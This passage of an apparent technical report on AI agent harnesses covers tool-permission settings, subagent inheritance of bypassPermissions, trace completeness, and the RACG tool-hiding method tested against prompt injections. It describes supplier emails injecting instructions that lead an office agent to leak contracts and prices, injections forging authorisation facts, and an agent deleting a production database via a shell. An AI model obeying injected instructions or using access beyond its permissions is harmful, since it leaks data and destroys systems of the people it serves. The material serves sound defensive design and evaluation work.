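OpenAI and Anthropic add to the confusion by using the name `allowed_tools` for different settings. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a setting that restricts the model to the listed tools while leaving every definition in the context. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the setting lets the listed tools run without approval, but Anthropic explains that unlisted tools remain available. In `bypassPermissions` mode, nearly all of those run without approval too. A developer used to OpenAI's setting might list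 only `read_mail` in Anthropic's and not realize that `send_mail` is still available.

### Subagents, summaries and traces

Giving each supplier's thread to a separate subagent keeps an injection in one thread out of the other subagents' contexts, but if they all use the employee's mail login, the subagent that reads the injection can still send email. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits bypassPermissions from the main session, which Anthropic says gives it full system access. Inheritance can also restrict a subagent: if the main session is in plan mode, the subagent stays in plan mode even if its own settings would let it edit files freely.

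Separate contexts can also leave gaps in the trace. Anthropic notes that the main agent doesn't see a subagent's intermediate tool calls, so a trace built from the main conversation would omit them. Scripts that call tools create the same gap, because their intermediate results never enter the conversation history, as Anthropic's *Manage tool context* explains. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* lets a developer reserve a tool for scripts, so that the model can't call it directly. These methods save tokens, but the harness has to record the calls itself to keep the trace complete.

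Compaction changes what the agent does next, so the trace needs both the summary and the history it replaced. In the third run, the summary alone would not have explained the leak. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code sends the existing conversation back to the model, with the same system prompt and tools, and adds a request for a summary at the end. The company does this to reuse cached text, but recording that one call in full also preserves both the old history, which is in the input, and the summary, which is the output.

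A full trace needs its own permissions because it contains a copy of any information the agent disclosed. An employee who can't open the contracts folder shouldn't be able to read those contracts in the trace store.

The same applies to an agent that diagnoses failures. It has to read the supplier's injection along with everything else in the trace, so it should have no tool that can send mail or change files. Otherwise, investigating the attack could trigger it again.

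### Capability minimisation and its results

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (June 2026) argue that designers should treat each tool visible to an agent as temporary authority. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), controls which tools the model can attempt to call.

Each tool has a description of what must be true before it runs and what it makes true afterwards. It also has a risk level and a set of authorisation facts, such as `recipient_confirmed`, that must hold before the model may see it. At every step, RACG does the following:

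1. If the task is complete, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise, it searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that would finish the task.
3. It takes the tools that could run next in that sequence.
4. It hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts don't all hold yet.
5. If this leaves nothing, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact. If there is no trusted tool for that, it asks for outside help.

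The score adds up the cost of the steps and a penalty for risk:

score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk,

where each step costs 1 and the risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The operator chooses λ. Suppose a safe sequence has six steps, and a shortcut has one step that uses a high-risk tool. The safe sequence scores 6 and the shortcut scores 1 + 4λ, so RACG prefers the safe one when λ is greater than 1.25.

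In the office task, RACG would show the model only `read_mail` while it reads the emails, so neither `search_files` nor `send_mail` would be visible when the injection arrives. Once the summary exists, RACG would show a tool that looks up the manager's address, and then `send_mail`.

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools, and on 240 injection attempts. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed every injection whose target tool was visible.

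| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The 10 that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed next | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The zeros follow from the design, because no agent in this test could call a hidden tool. The comparison is still useful, because showing only relevant tools removed nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped none of the injections. The tools the attacker wanted were among those that remained.

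Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon then replaced the simple program. All seven made the attacker's call in 25% of attempts when they saw the tools needed next, and in none with RACG, which used about 17% more tokens on average. The test's design may explain the identical rates. The researchers had built a dangerous shortcut into 25% of the tasks, and their software made the models choose a tool wherever it could, so a model that saw only the dangerous tool may have had no way to decline. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and had not yet tried RACG on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

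### When hiding a tool removes authority

Let V be the set of tools the model sees and C the set that the harness and the servers will run. Hiding a tool takes away the authority to use it only if

C ⊆ V,

meaning that nothing outside the visible list will run. Iyer and Babu state this assumption openly. The Kubernetes server broke it, and in Anthropic's kit a developer can break it by misreading one setting.

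The authorisation facts must also come from a source that an attacker can't influence. When the researchers let injections set those facts, the attack success rate with RACG rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without RACG. Some of the benchmark's own facts are questionable too, because reading an email is enough to establish both `recipient_confirmed` and `deletion_approved`. According to the paper, these facts come from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user, but a verified sender address doesn't show that the user wants to delete the message.

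The equation also works only for narrow tools. A shell counts as one visible tool, but an agent could use it with a token left on the machine to delete a production database, as happened at PocketOS. Even a narrow tool can do harm once the agent is authorised to use it. RACG would have prevented the contract leak in the second run but not the price leak in the third, because `send_mail` was both necessary and authorised in the third. Iyer and Babu list misuse after authorisation and bad arguments among the problems their method doesn't address.

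Hiding tools can make attacks harder to notice. In the first run, the company learned of the injection from the refused call to `search_files`. If the model never sees that tool, it may not attempt the search, and the trace may contain no sign that it would have. The company could still look for injections in the stored emails, but it would have lost its clearest warning.

Cost is another reason to keep the two decisions separate. Anthropic advises developers never to add or remove tools during a session, because doing so invalidates the cache for the whole conversation. In the office run traced earlier, revealing `send_mail` just before the last step would have made the provider reprocess about 22,650 tokens at full price. Doing this once is cheap, but the cost adds up for an agent whose tools change at every step of a long task. Claude Code's plan mode therefore keeps every tool definition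 in place and adds a message telling the model not to edit files. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting also preserves the cache, and it restricts which tools the model can call.

The best argument for hiding tools may be that it improves the model's performance. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions that didn't require a tool. Adding one related but unnecessary tool reduced the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so the definition alone must have changed its behaviour. A one-sentence instruction about when to use the tool recovered up to 45.6 percentage points, but some models then used the tool less on tasks that required it.

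For the office agent, it makes sense to write the permissions first and derive the list of visible tools from them. The agent then gets a short list that suits the task, and if the list is wrong, the harness still refuses any tool call the permissions don't allow.

### Separate measures for each design

The run that leaked the contract kept both rules in the context and recorded every action. Tests of context management and observability would have given it full marks. Each design therefore needs its own measures, and each needs two, because a developer can improve one number by making the other worse:

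| Design | Report together | How to raise the first number misleadingly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Harmful calls stopped, and legitimate calls refused | Refuse everything |
| Context management | Tasks completed per million tokens, and rules retained | Discard the rules with the old text |
| Observability | Actions recorded, and faults correctly located | Store every event without the links between them |

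At λ = 0.5, RACG stopped every injection but also failed half the tasks that required a risky tool, because it never showed the agent that tool. Surapani and colleagues would also consider the burden on users, the delay, compatibility with the company's existing identity systems, and whether the audit record survives. A check that asks the user about every email might not refuse any legitimate actions but still be too tiresome to keep.

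For context management, suppose one harness completes 90 of 100 tasks with 2 million tokens, and another completes 88 with 1.1 million. The second completes 80 tasks per million tokens, compared with 45 for the first. But if the second retains only 60% of the users' standing instructions, compared with 98% for the first, most companies should choose the first. To measure this difference, the test has to include steps where the instructions apply.

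The company can't calculate the share of actions recorded from the trace alone, because the trace doesn't show which actions are missing. It also needs an independent record, such as the mail server's log. If the server delivered 500 messages and the traces contain 480 of them, the harness recorded 96%. To test whether its investigators can locate faults, the company can plant some. If it plants 50 and they identify the right step in 30, they located 60%. Some of the planted faults should be like the outdated staff directory, where every call succeeds and the trace contains no error.
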